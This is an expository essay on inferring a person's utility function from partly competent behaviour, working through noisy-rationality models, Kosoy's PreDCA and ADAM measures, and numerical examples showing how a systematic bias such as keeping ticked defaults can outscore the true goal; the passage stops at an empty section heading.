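# When a person's systematic errors are mistaken for their goals: inferring utility functions from partly competent behaviour

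## What it means to infer goals from imperfect behaviour

Inferring goals from behaviour means watching what a person does and working backwards to what she wants. Economists, cognitive scientists and machine learning researchers all do it, and they all have to deal with the fact that people make mistakes, some of them repeatedly. Suppose a woman smokes every day and says she wants to quit. She may like smoking more than she minds the harm, and not mean what she says about quitting. Or she may care more about her health than about cigarettes but have a bias towards the present, so that she gives too little weight to the later damage when she decides whether to smoke. She will smoke this evening in either case, but a friend who wants to help her needs to know which explanation is right before deciding whether to give her cigarettes or help her quit.

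*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) uses a smoker like this to illustrate that a model can predict her behaviour very well and still be wrong about what she values. Keeping whichever theory predicts best, as scientists usually do, therefore does little to identify her values.

Some of the interest in the problem comes from people who design AI assistants. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) describe the task as building an agent that helps a human maximise her utility function when only she knows what it is, so the assistant must learn it. Asking her helps only so much because, as Evans and colleagues note in slides for a talk on their paper, people act on their preferences without being able to report them quantitatively. This makes it attractive to infer preferences from what people do.

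### From wanting to doing

A *policy* is the rule for what an agent does in every situation, including situations that never arise. The smoker's policy covers the cigarette after breakfast, which anyone can see. It also covers what she would do on a twelve-hour flight she will never take, or in a town where shops sold cigarettes only to people who ordered them a week ahead. An observer sees a small part of the policy and has to guess the rest.

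A *utility function* assigns a number to each outcome or history, with higher numbers for those a person wants more. When it assigns numbers to single steps instead, such as smoking a cigarette or going for a morning run, researchers call it a *reward function*.

How well a policy serves a utility function depends on how the world works. The *environment prior* is the set of beliefs about the world used to compute a policy's expected utility. If the smoker believed that cigarettes were harmless, her daily smoking would be consistent with valuing her health and having no bias towards the present. Evans and colleagues count false beliefs among the ordinary causes of bad choices. This smoker has read the warning on the packet, so her beliefs about the harm can stay fixed from here on.

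Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, use the term *planner* for whatever connects a person's wants to her actions. Formally, a planner is a map that turns a reward function into a policy, and it includes all of her rationality and irrationality. A planner and a reward function are compatible with a person if together they produce the policy she follows. If we consider only her smoking, a smoker has at least two compatible pairs: a flawless planner with a reward for smoking, and a present-biased planner with a reward for health.

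A small example with made-up numbers shows that a present-biased planner would behave as this woman does, broken resolutions included. Suppose a cigarette brings 4 units of pleasure at once and 6 units of harm two days later, a net loss of 2 on her own utility function. The simplest form of hyperbolic discounting, a prominent model of this bias, divides the value of anything *d* days away by 1 + *d*. A week ahead, the pleasure counts for 4/8 = 0.5 and the harm for 6/10 = 0.6, so she resolves not to smoke next Sunday. When Sunday comes, the pleasure counts for its full 4 and the harm for only 6/3 = 2, so she smokes. She then sincerely makes the same resolution about the following Sunday.

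If we model her as a flawless planner who gets a reward from smoking, we predict the same amount of smoking. We don't predict her resolutions to quit unless we add that she also enjoys making them, or enjoys what her friends say when she does. Nothing so far rules out a utility function that rewards making resolutions, since talk is behaviour too, though adding this reward looks ad hoc.

*Inverse reinforcement learning* is the machine learning name for inferring a reward function from behaviour. It reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, which starts from a reward function and searches for a policy that collects a lot of reward. According to Armstrong and Mindermann, copying the behaviour isn't enough when the machine has to outperform the human or work in new surroundings, or when someone needs to understand what it is pursuing. They add that a reward function is usually much shorter to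 state than a policy. An assistant that copied the smoker's policy would order her cigarettes on schedule, while one that had learned she values her health could help her quit, which she hasn't managed herself.

### Error as noise

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) criticises the whole approach, including its working assumption that human behaviour is well modelled as approximately maximising the satisfaction of preferences. Under that assumption, what we can infer about a person's goals depends almost entirely on what "approximately" means.

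The earliest algorithms had little room for it. As Armstrong and Mindermann tell the history, papers by Ng and Russell in 2000 and by Abbeel and Ng in 2004 looked for the reward function under which the observed policy most outperforms the alternatives. Ratliff and colleagues loosened this in 2006, so that some other policies could do better than the observed one, though by as little as possible. Most later work replaced the margin with a rule about chance, which goes by the name of *Boltzmann rationality*, or noisy rationality. Under this rule a person doesn't always take the best action, but she takes better actions more often:

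P(action) ∝ exp(α × expected utility of the action)

The number α sets how reliable she is. At α = 0 she chooses at random, and as α grows without limit she becomes a perfect maximiser. Armstrong and Mindermann grant that noisy rationality explains human behaviour better on various data sets. It also sensibly makes mistakes rarer the more utility they lose, and it allows the same person to make a mistake today and not tomorrow.

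Two candidate utility functions for the smoker show how the rule treats mistakes. In the "health" function a smoke-free day is worth 1 more than a smoking day, and in the "smoking" function it is worth 1 less. With α = 2, the probability of a smoke-free day under the health function is e²/(e² + 1), about 88%, and the probability of a smoking day under the smoking function is the same. Each smoke-free day therefore multiplies the odds in favour of the health function by e², about 7.4, and each smoking day divides them by the same factor.

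Suppose she smokes on 3 days out of 30. The 27 smoke-free days outweigh the other three, and an observer who began with no opinion ends up with odds of e⁴⁸ to 1 for health. This is the right answer if those three cigarettes were slips.

Now suppose she smokes on all 30 days. The odds are then e⁶⁰ to 1 in favour of the smoking function. An observer who is convinced that she wants to be healthy can try to save the health function by lowering α, which means treating her choices as noisier. But even at α = 0, where every day is a coin flip, the probability of smoking 30 days in a row is about one in a billion. The smoking function at α = 2 gives the same month a probability of about 2%. If she does want to be healthy, watching her for longer makes the inference worse, because each further day of smoking adds evidence for the wrong conclusion. The more she values her health, the less likely smoking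 is under the noise rule, and the more strongly each day's cigarette counts against the health function.

But her error has a pattern, and noise has to be patternless. *Description length* makes this difference exact. It is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces an object, also called Kolmogorov complexity and written K. Its value depends somewhat on the programming language, which matters later. Imagine a woman who has mostly given up smoking but still smokes on 20 scattered days of the year, for no reason that she or anybody else can find. The only way to specify the days is to list them, and picking out 20 days from 365 takes about 108 bits. If the next year goes the same way, the list for both years takes about 220 bits, and it keeps growing for as long as she keeps slipping. Another woman smokes whenever she has a drink in her hand. That rule fits in one line, however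 many years it covers.

A *random slip* is an error whose occurrences can't be described more briefly than by listing them. A *systematic bias* is an error that recurs in a describable kind of situation and pushes choice the same way each time. Most real habits probably lie between the two, where a rule covers most of the lapses but nobody can explain the rest. The daily smoker is near the systematic extreme.

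Evans and colleagues object to the noise model for this reason, writing that "human deviations from optimality are more systematic." They point to lasting false beliefs, poor planning, and biases such as time inconsistency (making plans and later abandoning them, as the smoker does). In one example, a diner prone to temptation ends up at a donut shop in two episodes out of three, and a model that allows for noise but not for temptation infers that he prefers donuts. Armstrong and Mindermann likewise conclude that repeated suboptimal actions distort an inference that assumes noise.

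### Treating a person as partly competent

An obvious repair is to write the bias into the planner, as Evans and colleagues do for false beliefs and hyperbolic discounting. This makes good sense when the person has the biases that the planner includes. But the modeller has to choose the right biases in advance, and there are many candidates. Armstrong and Mindermann mention time inconsistency, loss aversion "and hundreds of others", on top of forgetting, limited planning and false beliefs. If the modeller omits a bias, the model can only account for its effects as noise or as part of the utility function.

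So it would be nice to have a method that doesn't need a list of the person's errors. People do something like this when they watch chess. A beginner loses most of her games and blunders in ways that no spectator could catalogue, yet nobody doubts that she's trying to win, because her moves serve winning far better than random moves would. Spectators can infer her goal from this partial competence without a theory of her blunders.

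Vanessa Kosoy, who works on a mathematical theory of agents for AI alignment, develops this idea in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023). She writes that real agents "are not ideal", and she wants a theory that can tell which systems are agents, and of what kind, without assuming a particular utility function. One intended use is learning human values by treating humans as agents. Roughly, her proposal looks for a utility function and an environment prior under which the observed policy performs well, with a penalty on description length to rule out contrived interpretations. Without the penalty, a utility function that rewards following exactly that policy would make anyone look perfect. Armstrong and Mindermann doubt that behaviour alone can ever settle what someone wants, but Kosoy argues that it can.

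Kosoy is unconvinced by the objection that humans are too irrational to have utility functions. She suspects that much of the research behind it doesn't replicate. More importantly, people recognise irrational behaviour as irrational, and learning about it changes their behaviour unless the matter is too small to bother with. She concludes that irrationality is better viewed as some mixture of limited computation or information, error terms that vanish in the relevant limit, and noise or other effects from outside the person's reasoning, rather than as a fundamental fact about what people prefer.

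The smoker is an awkward case for that argument. She recognises her habit as a mistake, which supports the view that smoking isn't among her goals. But she still smokes every day, and that isn't noise in any ordinary sense. Kosoy allows that preferences that shift over time, such as those in hyperbolic discounting, may require extending the framework, though she also thinks the simple version might handle them.

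At first sight, a partial-competence method seems to handle the smoker easily. Suppose that she also wears a seat belt, goes to the dentist, cooks vegetables and looks both ways before crossing the road. A policy picked at random would do almost none of this. Even with the smoking, her behaviour as a whole serves her health far better than chance, so the method can infer that health is a goal without modelling hyperbolic discounting.

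Health isn't the only candidate, though. Another utility function could agree with her true one about seat belts, dentists, vegetables and traffic, but put a positive value on a daily cigarette. This is a *rival utility function*, a false candidate that matches the true one except that it values what the bias produces. Her behaviour serves the rival better than it serves her true utility function, because the rival counts the cigarettes as a gain. The rival's only disadvantage is that it takes more bits to describe, and because her error is systematic, it may need very few extra bits. A method that searches for goals she serves well could then conclude that she wants the cigarette. How often must an error recur, and how few extra bits must the rival need, before such a method mistakes the bias for a goal?

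## How a partial-competence model scores a candidate utility function

To compare utility functions, we need a number for how well a person's behaviour serves each of them. Suppose the smoker makes ten choices, each between a healthier and a less healthy option. She takes the healthier option in nine of them, such as wearing her seat belt, keeping her dentist's appointment and cooking vegetables, and in the other she smokes. Her policy is the list of her ten choices, one of 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible lists. The candidate utility function, "health", gives one point for each healthier option she takes.

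We first compute the expected utility of her policy under the environment prior. If every healthier option pays off for certain, this is 9. In real life a seat belt helps only in a crash, so its value depends on the probability of a crash, which the environment prior supplies.

Then we ask what share of policies would do at least as well. This requires a *policy prior*, a probability distribution over the policies we compare with hers. The simplest prior treats all 1,024 lists as equally likely, as if she had tossed a coin for each answer. Ten lists contain exactly nine healthier options and one contains all ten, so 11 of the 1,024 match or beat hers. The *competence score* is minus the base-2 logarithm of this share, −log₂(11/1,024), or about 6.5 bits. Each extra bit halves the share of policies that do at least as well.

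| Healthier options taken | Policies that do at least as well | Competence score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 10 bits |
| 9 | 11 | 6.5 bits |
| 8 | 56 | 4.2 bits |
| 7 | 176 | 2.5 bits |
| 5 | 638 | 0.7 bits |
| 0 | 1,024 | 0 bits |

The score depends only on how the utility function ranks the policies, so doubling every utility doesn't affect it. Changing the relative stakes can alter the ranking, and therefore the score. Suppose another version of the health function gives five points for refusing the cigarette and one for each of the other nine healthier options. Her policy still earns 9 points, now out of 14, and 383 policies do at least as well. Her competence score drops to 1.4 bits, even though she made the same ten choices, because this version gives more weight to the one she got wrong.

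The competence score does not depend on whether her mistakes have a pattern. Getting eight out of ten right scores 4.2 bits whether the two errors are unrelated or she made both with a drink in her hand.

### Paying for complexity

A high competence score is easy to get with a silly utility function. Take one that gives 1 to exactly her list of answers and 0 to any other. Only her own policy does as well, so the competence score is the full 10 bits, more than health gets. The last step of the scoring deals with this by subtracting the candidate's description length:

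S(U) = −log₂ Pr[a random policy does at least as well under U] − K(U)

Writing down the silly function means writing down the list, which takes about ten bits if the list has no shorter description. Those ten bits cancel the function's entire gain. If her errors follow a rule, the list may well have a shorter description.

The subtraction also shows how little ten choices can establish. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the health function takes 30 bits to write in some programming language and a flat function, which values everything equally, takes 5. Every policy does equally well under the flat function, so its competence score is 0 and its total is −5. The health function's total is lower, at 6.5 − 30 = −23.5. If she instead makes a hundred choices and takes the healthier option in ninety, her accuracy is the same, but the competence score rises to about 56 bits and the health function's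 total to about 26, well above −5. Changing the programming language can shift each description length by a constant, which could easily outweigh a difference of a few bits but matters less as the record of choices grows.

### The score as a probability

This way of scoring comes from Precursor Detection, Classification and Assistance (PreDCA), which Kosoy proposed in 2022 as a design for an AI that helps its user without anyone writing down the user's goals. The AI looks for its "precursors", the agents that could have prevented it from existing by acting differently, and works out which of them is the user. It then infers her utility function, using only her policy from before the AI existed, and acts on that function. The AI therefore gains nothing by changing what she wants.

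In the proposal's notation, G is the program that produces the person's behaviour, G* is the policy it actually follows, ⌈G⌉ is the boundary between the person and the rest of the world, and ξ is the policy prior. The probability that her utility function is U is then

Pr[U] ∝ 2^(−K(U)) / Pr_{π∼ξ}[U(⌈G⌉, π) ≥ U(⌈G⌉, G*)]

S(U) is the base-2 logarithm of the right-hand side, so each additional bit of score doubles a candidate's weight. In the hundred-choice example, health scores 31 bits higher than the flat function, which makes it about two billion times as probable.

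PreDCA also uses the competence score minus K(U) to decide which program to attribute the observed behaviour to. Infinitely many programs could have produced the behaviour that the AI observed, and PreDCA picks the one with the highest value, meaning the one that looks most like an agent.

The formula resembles Bayes' rule with 2^(−K(U)) as the prior, and the match is exact under a particular model of human error. Suppose every candidate ranks all 1,024 policies without ties, and the policy prior is uniform. The share of policies at least as good as the r-th best is then r/1,024, so the formula treats the chance that a person follows the r-th best policy as proportional to 1/r. Under this model she follows the best policy about 13% of the time and one of the best eleven about 40% of the time, whereas someone choosing by coin toss would follow one of the best eleven about 1% of the time.

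So the method contains a planner in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense, though a very generic one. The planner includes no present bias or temptation, only a tendency towards better policies. The method is attractive because nobody has to list the person's errors in advance, but the claim that better policies are more likely, in a particular proportion, is still an assumption about how people err.

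### From measuring intelligence to finding goals

The idea grew out of attempts to measure intelligence. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007) collected experts' informal definitions of intelligence, extracted their common features and turned them into a single formula that applies to any machine. Kosoy summarises the measure as, essentially, a policy's expected utility under the *Solomonoff prior*, a set of beliefs that gives more weight to worlds that shorter programs can generate. AIXI, Hutter's idealised agent, gets the highest possible score. It starts from the Solomonoff prior, learns from what it observes and always maximises expected utility, though no computer could run it exactly.

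In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy describes two major limitations of this measure, besides those it shares with AIXI. First, the score depends on the choice of *universal Turing machine*, the abstract computer whose programs the Solomonoff prior counts, and no theorem guarantees that this dependence is small. For some choices, even AIXI acts stupidly and might repeat one action forever, because its prior gives too much weight to the possibility that any other action leads to permanently low reward. Second, the measure depends on a choice of utility function, because it treats reward as part of what the agent observes. This is a serious restriction if we want to infer someone's utility function.

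An intermediate proposal, *Updateless Intelligence Metrics in the Multiverse*, made the utility function U an explicit subscript in the formula, so a program's measured intelligence depends on the choice of U. In an early comment, Kosoy suggested inverting such a metric by holding the agent fixed and finding the U for which it scores as highly intelligent. Another participant doubted that maximising over U would give a satisfactory answer, and asked what utility function this would assign to a committee. The right answer seems to be some fair compromise between the members, but a real committee is usually too inefficient for its decisions to reveal one.

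Directly inverting the Legg-Hutter measure wouldn't work even for one person. A utility function that gives every outcome the maximum value has the highest expected utility no matter what she does, so she would appear to be extremely intelligent and indifferent between all outcomes. Comparing her policy with alternatives removes this problem, because they all do equally well under that function.

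Kosoy's next version, a comment on "goal-directed intelligence", made such a comparison. She pointed out that requiring a policy to be optimal for some utility function and some beliefs rules nothing out, and that contrived beliefs can make a policy optimal as easily as a contrived utility function can. A smoker who was certain that the world would end if she skipped a cigarette would be behaving optimally for almost any goal. Kosoy therefore penalised contrived beliefs as well as contrived goals, and considered how complex a policy has to be to do as well as the observed one.

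### ADAM

The 2023 form of the idea is the *Algorithmic Descriptive Agency Measure*, or ADAM, which *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* offers as a tentative definition of how agentic a policy is. Fix one universal Turing machine as the language for measuring description length. Every universal machine M also defines a Solomonoff prior, written ζ_M, so choosing M amounts to choosing what the agent believes about the world. For a policy π, ADAM is

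g(π) = sup over U, M of ( min { K(π′) : E_{ζ_M, π′}[U] ≥ E_{ζ_M, π}[U] } − K(U, M) )

For a given utility function U and beliefs M, the formula starts with the length of the shortest program for any policy π′ whose expected utility is at least as high as that of π. It then subtracts the length of the shortest program that outputs U and M together. The final value is the supremum ("sup") of this difference over all pairs of U and M, meaning the least upper bound, which is used in case no pair quite reaches it. A high value means that serving some goal as well as π does takes a long program, even though the goal and the beliefs are short to state.

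For inferring what someone wants, Kosoy simplifies the problem by assuming that we know the prior ζ. This gives the "semidescriptive" measure:

g₀(π) = sup over U of ( min { K(π′) : E_{ζ, π′}[U] ≥ E_{ζ, π}[U] } − K(U) )

The candidates for the person's utility function are those whose scores reach the supremum or come close to it. A function that rewards only following π takes about as many bits to describe as π does. Since π is one of the policies that do at least as well as π, the shortest of those policies can't be longer than π, so the contrived function scores roughly zero or less.

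Without a known prior, some changes in beliefs can be offset by changes in values, leaving the decision problem exactly as it was, so no behaviour could show which combination is right. Kosoy suggests trying to recover only a kind of product of the two in this case. An AI that did so would be unsure how much of the smoker's behaviour came from her beliefs about tobacco and how much from what she wants.

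ADAM replaces the share of policies in S(U) with the length of the simplest one. The two are close relatives, as one of Kosoy's variants shows:

g′(π) = sup over U, M of ( log 1/Pr_{π′∼ξ}[E_{ζ_M, π′}[U] ≥ E_{ζ_M, π}[U]] − K(U, M) )

For a fixed M, the part in brackets is essentially S(U), with a policy prior ξ that makes policies with short programs more likely. A policy with a program of K bits has probability roughly 2^(−K) under this prior, so the simplest adequate policy alone contributes a share of about that size. Therefore, g′ can't exceed g by more than a constant. Another variant, g″, drops the search for the best interpretation and takes the logarithm of the average of 1/Pr over all pairs of U and M, weighted by simplicity. It is at least as large as g′, up to a constant, because the best pair contributes to the average. Whether all three agree up to a constant is an open problem.

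Kosoy lists four properties of g:

- AIXI's score is infinite, because no computable policy does as well as it does.
- A computable policy can't score more than its own description length, up to a constant. She interprets g as roughly how many of the bits needed to describe a policy contribute to its agency.
- There are computable policies with scores as high as you like, in which nearly all of the description length counts towards agency.
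- Switching to a different universal Turing machine changes g only by a constant, which the Legg-Hutter measure can't offer.

She slightly prefers g to the other two because she can prove the third property in full only for g. Her semidescriptive measure g₀, which is the one for inferring goals, only partly satisfies the fourth property. It is stable when the language for description lengths changes and the prior stays fixed, but not when the prior changes too.

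A policy can be complicated without being agentic. A long random string of actions has a long description, but Kosoy conjectures that randomly generated policies score on average no more than about the description length of the program that generated them. She also shows that a policy that needs only n internal states can score at most on the order of n log n, though she doesn't know whether any policy comes close to that.

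### When the best policy is a short program

An awkward consequence of ADAM is that the health function scores close to zero on our ten choices if we use description lengths, as g₀ does, instead of counting policies. This is because "Take the healthier option every time" is a perfect policy for that function, and its program is barely longer than the function itself. The score would stay close to zero even after a million healthy choices. The uniform policy prior gave the smoker 6.5 bits because it treated the perfect policy as one list among 1,024, so the score depends heavily on the choice of policy prior.

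A commenter on *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* raised a more general version of this objection, which is that explicit optimisation algorithms are short. A program that approximates AIXI needs the utility function, a fixed amount of general machinery and a number that sets how good the approximation is. That number can be enormous and still take very few bits to specify, so the program would plausibly be an extremely capable agent with a low ADAM score. Kosoy agreed, and replied that she expects this version of ADAM "to only be a toy model". In answer to another comment, she noted that if utility depends on only finitely many time steps, the optimal policy has a finite description, which limits how high the score can be.

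Her remedy is to count computation as well as description length. The earlier comment on goal-directed intelligence already had such a measure, which combined the length of a program with the time and memory needed to prepare and run the policy, each with its own weight. In chess, for example, the rules fit on a page, and so does a program that plays perfectly by searching every possible continuation, so a grandmaster's play doesn't earn a high score by description length alone. But that search would never finish in practice. Once running time counts, playing as well as a grandmaster has a high complexity while checking who has won still has a low one, so skilled play can earn a high score. This seems right for people, who also have to choose with limited time and memory, but the weighted version is less simple than the original, and somebody has to set the weights.

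### Neighbouring measures and later revisions

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) distinguishes inferring which goal a system is optimising, as inverse reinforcement learning does, from measuring how far the system can be seen as optimising a goal at all. ADAM is meant to do both, since the height of the maximum measures agency and the utility function that reaches it is the inferred goal. The closest earlier work that the paper names, by Orseau and colleagues in 2018, also uses a Solomonoff prior over utility functions, and computes the probability that a system is an agent and not "just a device". But it models behaviour as *ε-greedy*, meaning that the agent takes the best action except for a small fraction of the time, when it acts at random. This brings back the assumption that errors have no pattern, which a competence score was meant to avoid.

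The scoring in Kosoy's framework has changed less than the rest of it. PreDCA became Physicalist Superimitation and later Computational Superimitation. *Superimitation* means taking another agent's policy and pursuing the same goals significantly better, and ADAM now determines what counts as an agent. The variant g′ still uses PreDCA's share of policies. The notes Kosoy has added to the 2023 post do not change the definition of ADAM.

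The larger revision is to the theory the AI uses to locate its user in the physical world. Kosoy and Appel's *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* describes agents whose hypotheses cover both the physical world and the results of computations, and gives a mathematical way to determine which computations the universe is running. The theory originally included a "monotonicity principle", under which a utility function could not treat the running of a computation as bad. People do have such preferences, for instance against suffering, if suffering is a kind of computation. In a later review of the paper, Kosoy called this the strongest objection to it. She has since reported a seemingly satisfactory solution and renamed the theory Formal Computational Realism.

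None of these changes removes a difficulty with partial competence that Kosoy points out in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*. She writes that we can presumably infer a utility function more or less perfectly only when the agency score is very large, but an agent like that is already close to optimal and doesn't need help. At any finite score the inference has some error, which might cancel whatever the AI gains by optimising better than the person does. When PreDCA was new, she suspected that the remaining ambiguity was harmless enough to resolve arbitrarily or with some risk-averse rule. For the smoker, the ambiguity could include whether the AI should buy her cigarettes.

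## Why a consistent error can outscore the true goal

A rival utility function U′ beats the true one, U, whenever S(U′) is larger than S(U). Each S is a competence score, C, minus a description length, K, so rearranging gives the condition

C(U′) − C(U) > K(U′) − K(U)

The left side is the competence the rival adds by counting the person's errors as successes. The right side is the number of extra bits needed to describe the rival.

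Suppose a woman wants to spend as little as possible. Over a year she makes 100 equally important choices between a cheaper option and a more expensive one. In 80 of them she has to pick an option herself, and she always picks the cheaper one. In the other 20, a company has already ticked the box for the more expensive option, such as travel insurance she doesn't need, and she always leaves it ticked. An option that takes effect unless the person changes it is called a *default*.

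Her true utility function, thrift, gives one point for each cheaper option she chooses, so she earns 80 points. Of the 2¹⁰⁰ policies in the uniform policy prior, about 7.07 × 10²⁰ earn 80 points or more. That is roughly one policy in 1.8 billion, which gives a competence score of 30.7 bits.

The rival scores the 80 choices without a ticked box the same way thrift does, and gives a point for keeping the default in each of the other 20. Under the rival she earns all 100 points. No other policy does, so the competence score is 100 bits, about 69 more than under thrift. If "where there is a default, keep it" adds 20 bits to the description, the rival is still ahead by about 49 bits, which makes it more than 500 trillion times as probable as thrift. Someone using the method would conclude, with great confidence, that she wants to save money except when a box is already ticked, and then wants to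 keep the default.

### Why patternless errors are safe

Suppose she makes the same number of mistakes, but they fall on 20 choices with nothing in common. Thrift still scores 30.7 bits, because the competence score depends only on the number of mistakes. A rival that counts these 20 mistakes as successes still scores 100. But the rival's description has to specify which 20 choices it treats differently, and there are about 5.4 × 10²⁰ ways to pick 20 choices out of 100. Specifying one of them takes 68.9 bits, which uses up all but 0.4 bits of the rival's gain. Stating that the list has 20 entries takes more than 0.4 bits, so thrift still scores higher overall.

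There is usually no shorter way to write such a list. *Goals and short descriptions*, an essay on goal-directedness, makes the general point that most lookup tables are incompressible.

The gain and the length of the list nearly cancel because they are logarithms of similar numbers. A rival that she serves perfectly gains the logarithm of the number of policies with 20 mistakes or fewer, since those are the policies that match or beat hers under thrift. The list's length in bits is the logarithm of the number of policies with exactly 20 mistakes. About three quarters of the policies with 20 mistakes or fewer have exactly 20, so the two logarithms differ by less than half a bit. The same holds for other numbers of mistakes, to within a few bits, as long as she is right more often than wrong.

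As a rule of thumb, at least for fully consistent errors, a score like this absorbs an error into the goal when the error can be described more briefly than by listing the occasions on which it happened. This is almost exactly what separates a systematic bias from a random slip. That is a problem because modelling partial competence was supposed to help with biases, while noise models could already handle slips.

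### What a bias costs to describe

The 20 bits in the example are an invented figure, and probably a low one. Twenty bits are enough to pick one item out of about a million. That might do if the programming language already has a concept of a default and the rival's description only has to refer to it. If the description has to define forms, boxes and what it means for someone else to have ticked one, it could take hundreds of bits. Some of those bits don't count against the rival, because the description of thrift also has to refer to choices and options. But with 100 choices, the rival wins only if its description is less than 69 bits longer than that of thrift, and it isn't obvious that it would be.

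Armstrong and Mindermann argue that any reasonable account of a person's biases contains a great deal of numerical information. Their example is anchoring, which they illustrate with an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they were willing to pay for goods. A full description of anchoring would have to include how strong it is, why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine, and which people are more susceptible. Their argument is about describing the planner and the reward function together, but a rival description that reproduced every effect of anchoring would have to include much the same numbers.

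However, a rival goal doesn't have to reproduce every effect. It can still outscore the true goal if it includes a crude version of the bias and the remaining deviations are counted as mistakes.

### Varying the consistency

Suppose the thrifty woman keeps the default in only 15 of the 20 cases and unticks the box in the other five. Now 85 of her choices are right under thrift, which scores 41.9 bits, and 95 are right under the rival, which scores 73.8. The rival's score is still about 32 bits higher, which leaves a lead of about 12 after subtracting the 20 bits needed to describe it.

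| Defaults kept, out of 20 | Thrift | Rival | Rival's gain | Rival's lead after paying 20 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 30.7 | 100 | 69.3 | 49.3 |
| 15 | 41.9 | 73.8 | 31.8 | 11.8 |
| 14 | 44.5 | 69.8 | 25.3 | 5.3 |
| 13 | 47.1 | 66.0 | 18.9 | −1.1 |
| 10 | 55.9 | 55.9 | 0 | −20 |
| 5 | 73.8 | 41.9 | −31.8 | −51.8 |

Before the description penalty, the rival leads whenever she keeps the default in more than half of the 20 cases, because the two functions disagree about all of these and agree about the other 80 choices. After its 20-bit penalty, the rival leads only if she keeps the default in at least 14 of the 20.

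In the 15-out-of-20 case, another false candidate outscores the tidy rival. This function values the default only in the 15 cases where she kept it. Describing it takes the original 20 bits, about 14 more to identify those 15 cases among the 20 choices with a default, and a few more to state how many there are. But her choices serve it perfectly, and it leads thrift by about 20 bits, compared with the tidy rival's 12. Exceptions take few bits to list when they all fall within a small, describable group.

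### More data makes it worse

If she continues this way for 1,000 choices, getting 800 right and keeping the default in the other 200, thrift scores about 283 bits and the rival scores 1,000, so the gain grows to about 717 bits. The rule about defaults still takes only about 20 bits to state, which leaves the rival ahead by about 697 bits.

As long as one choice in five is a mistake of this kind, each new choice adds about 0.72 bits to the gain. The number of bits needed to describe the bias therefore affects only how long the rival takes to overtake. If the description takes 20 bits, the rival is ahead by the 35th choice. If it takes 500 bits, which would easily have kept thrift ahead in the original example, the rival is ahead after about 700 choices. This weakens the argument from the complexity of real biases, at least for habits that a person repeats thousands of times. When the slips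 are random, the list of them grows as fast as the gain. Listing 200 slips in 1,000 choices takes 716.9 bits, so watching her for longer never puts that rival meaningfully ahead.

Steinhardt and Evans describe a similar build-up in an essay on the pitfalls of inverse reinforcement learning. Alice has nine days to do a tedious task, such as writing a paper, and leaves it until the last possible day. After six days of delay, a model that allows only for noise assigns a very high probability to her not caring about the task. A model that allows for hyperbolic discounting never assigns this a high probability.

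When Alice finally does the work, that one surprising action undoes the first model's mistake. Its estimate of how much she cares returns to roughly where it began, because the model now treats the whole sequence as very noisy. A single action has much less effect on the competence score. If the thrifty woman unticks one of her 200 boxes, thrift's score rises by about 2 bits and the rival's falls by about 10, but the rival still leads by about 685 bits.

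Paul Christiano imagines having unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any possible sequence of observations. He considers it a wide open problem how to use these to find a reasonable approximation to what she wants. Even a perfect prediction of her behaviour doesn't show which parts of it are mistakes, so we also need a model of her errors. In the example, "wants to save money and falls for defaults" and "wants to save money and keep defaults" predict the same 1,000 choices, but an assistant should untick the boxes only if the first is true.

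### Stakes

So far each choice has mattered equally. Suppose instead that some choices are large and others small, and that any one large choice matters more than all the small ones together.

In the first version there are 80 large choices and 20 small ones, and companies tick boxes only on the small ones. She gets every large choice right and every small one wrong. A policy does at least as well as she does only if it gets all 80 large choices right, but its small choices don't matter, so there are 2²⁰ such policies and thrift scores 80 bits. The rival scores 100 bits, but its description is 20 bits longer, so the two tie.

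In the second version there are 20 large choices and 80 small ones, and the ticked boxes are on the large ones, such as an expensive mortgage or a pension with high fees. She gets every small choice right and every large one wrong. Any policy that gets even one large choice right beats hers, and all but about one policy in a million do. Thrift's competence score is practically zero, so the rival gains nearly 100 bits. Under this score, the errors she would most want an assistant to correct are the ones most easily mistaken for her goals.

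The first version offers some support to Kosoy's argument in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* that people correct the errors they learn about, apart from minor ones. If she is right, the errors that last will mostly be small, and a rival can gain at most one bit from each small choice. But over 1,000 choices in the same proportions, the rival gains 200 bits from the 200 small mistakes, and its description is still 20 bits long.

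### Which simplifications matter

Limiting her to two options per choice barely affects the argument and, if anything, understates the problem. With four options, one right and three wrong, the rival that assigns value to defaults gains about 101 bits instead of 69. The list of random slips also grows by about 32 bits, because it now has to record which wrong option she took each time.

Treating the choices as independent matters more. The example counts 20 ticked boxes as 20 separate decisions. If they were really 20 renewals of one subscription, which she overlooked once and never thought about again, it would be fairer to count 81 choices with one mistake. Only 82 policies do at least as well under thrift, so the rival gains just 6.4 bits, and thrift outscores it. A daily habit like smoking lies somewhere in between, because the smoker could refuse each cigarette, but her earlier smoking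 influences each choice.

The result is most sensitive to the uniform policy prior, which compares her with people who choose by tossing coins. We could instead compare her with people who keep a default nine times out of ten and toss a coin for everything else. Keeping 20 defaults would then be unremarkable. Thrift's competence score would rise to about 54 bits and the rival's would fall to about 83, cutting the rival's gain from 69 bits to 29. That is still more than the 20 bits needed to describe the rival, so the rival would still win. This change of prior also helps only if we already know about the bias, and the method was attractive mainly because it didn't require that knowledge.

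Using description lengths, as ADAM does, changes the outcome more. The simplest policy that serves the rival perfectly is her own, roughly "take the cheaper option, but keep any default". Its program is about 20 bits longer than the one for "take the cheaper option". If no shorter program gets 80 choices right, the rival gains about 20 bits of competence and loses about 20 to the length of its description. This near-tie remains when she makes 1,000 choices, because neither program gets longer.

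The drawback of this protection is that thrift, like the health function earlier, scores close to zero however many good choices she makes. The uniform prior makes all her choices count as strong evidence of a goal, including the 20 bad ones, which point to a different goal from the 80 good ones.

Kosoy's proposal to count computing time as well might help with defaults, because leaving a box ticked takes no thought, unlike comparing prices. What she does may be the easiest way to get 80 choices right. In that case, thrift would get the same competence score as the rival and be chosen because it is shorter. But this would only keep mistakes that save effort from being taken for goals. It wouldn't help with a smoker who makes the effort to work out where to buy cigarettes on a public holiday.

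### Defaults and other real biases

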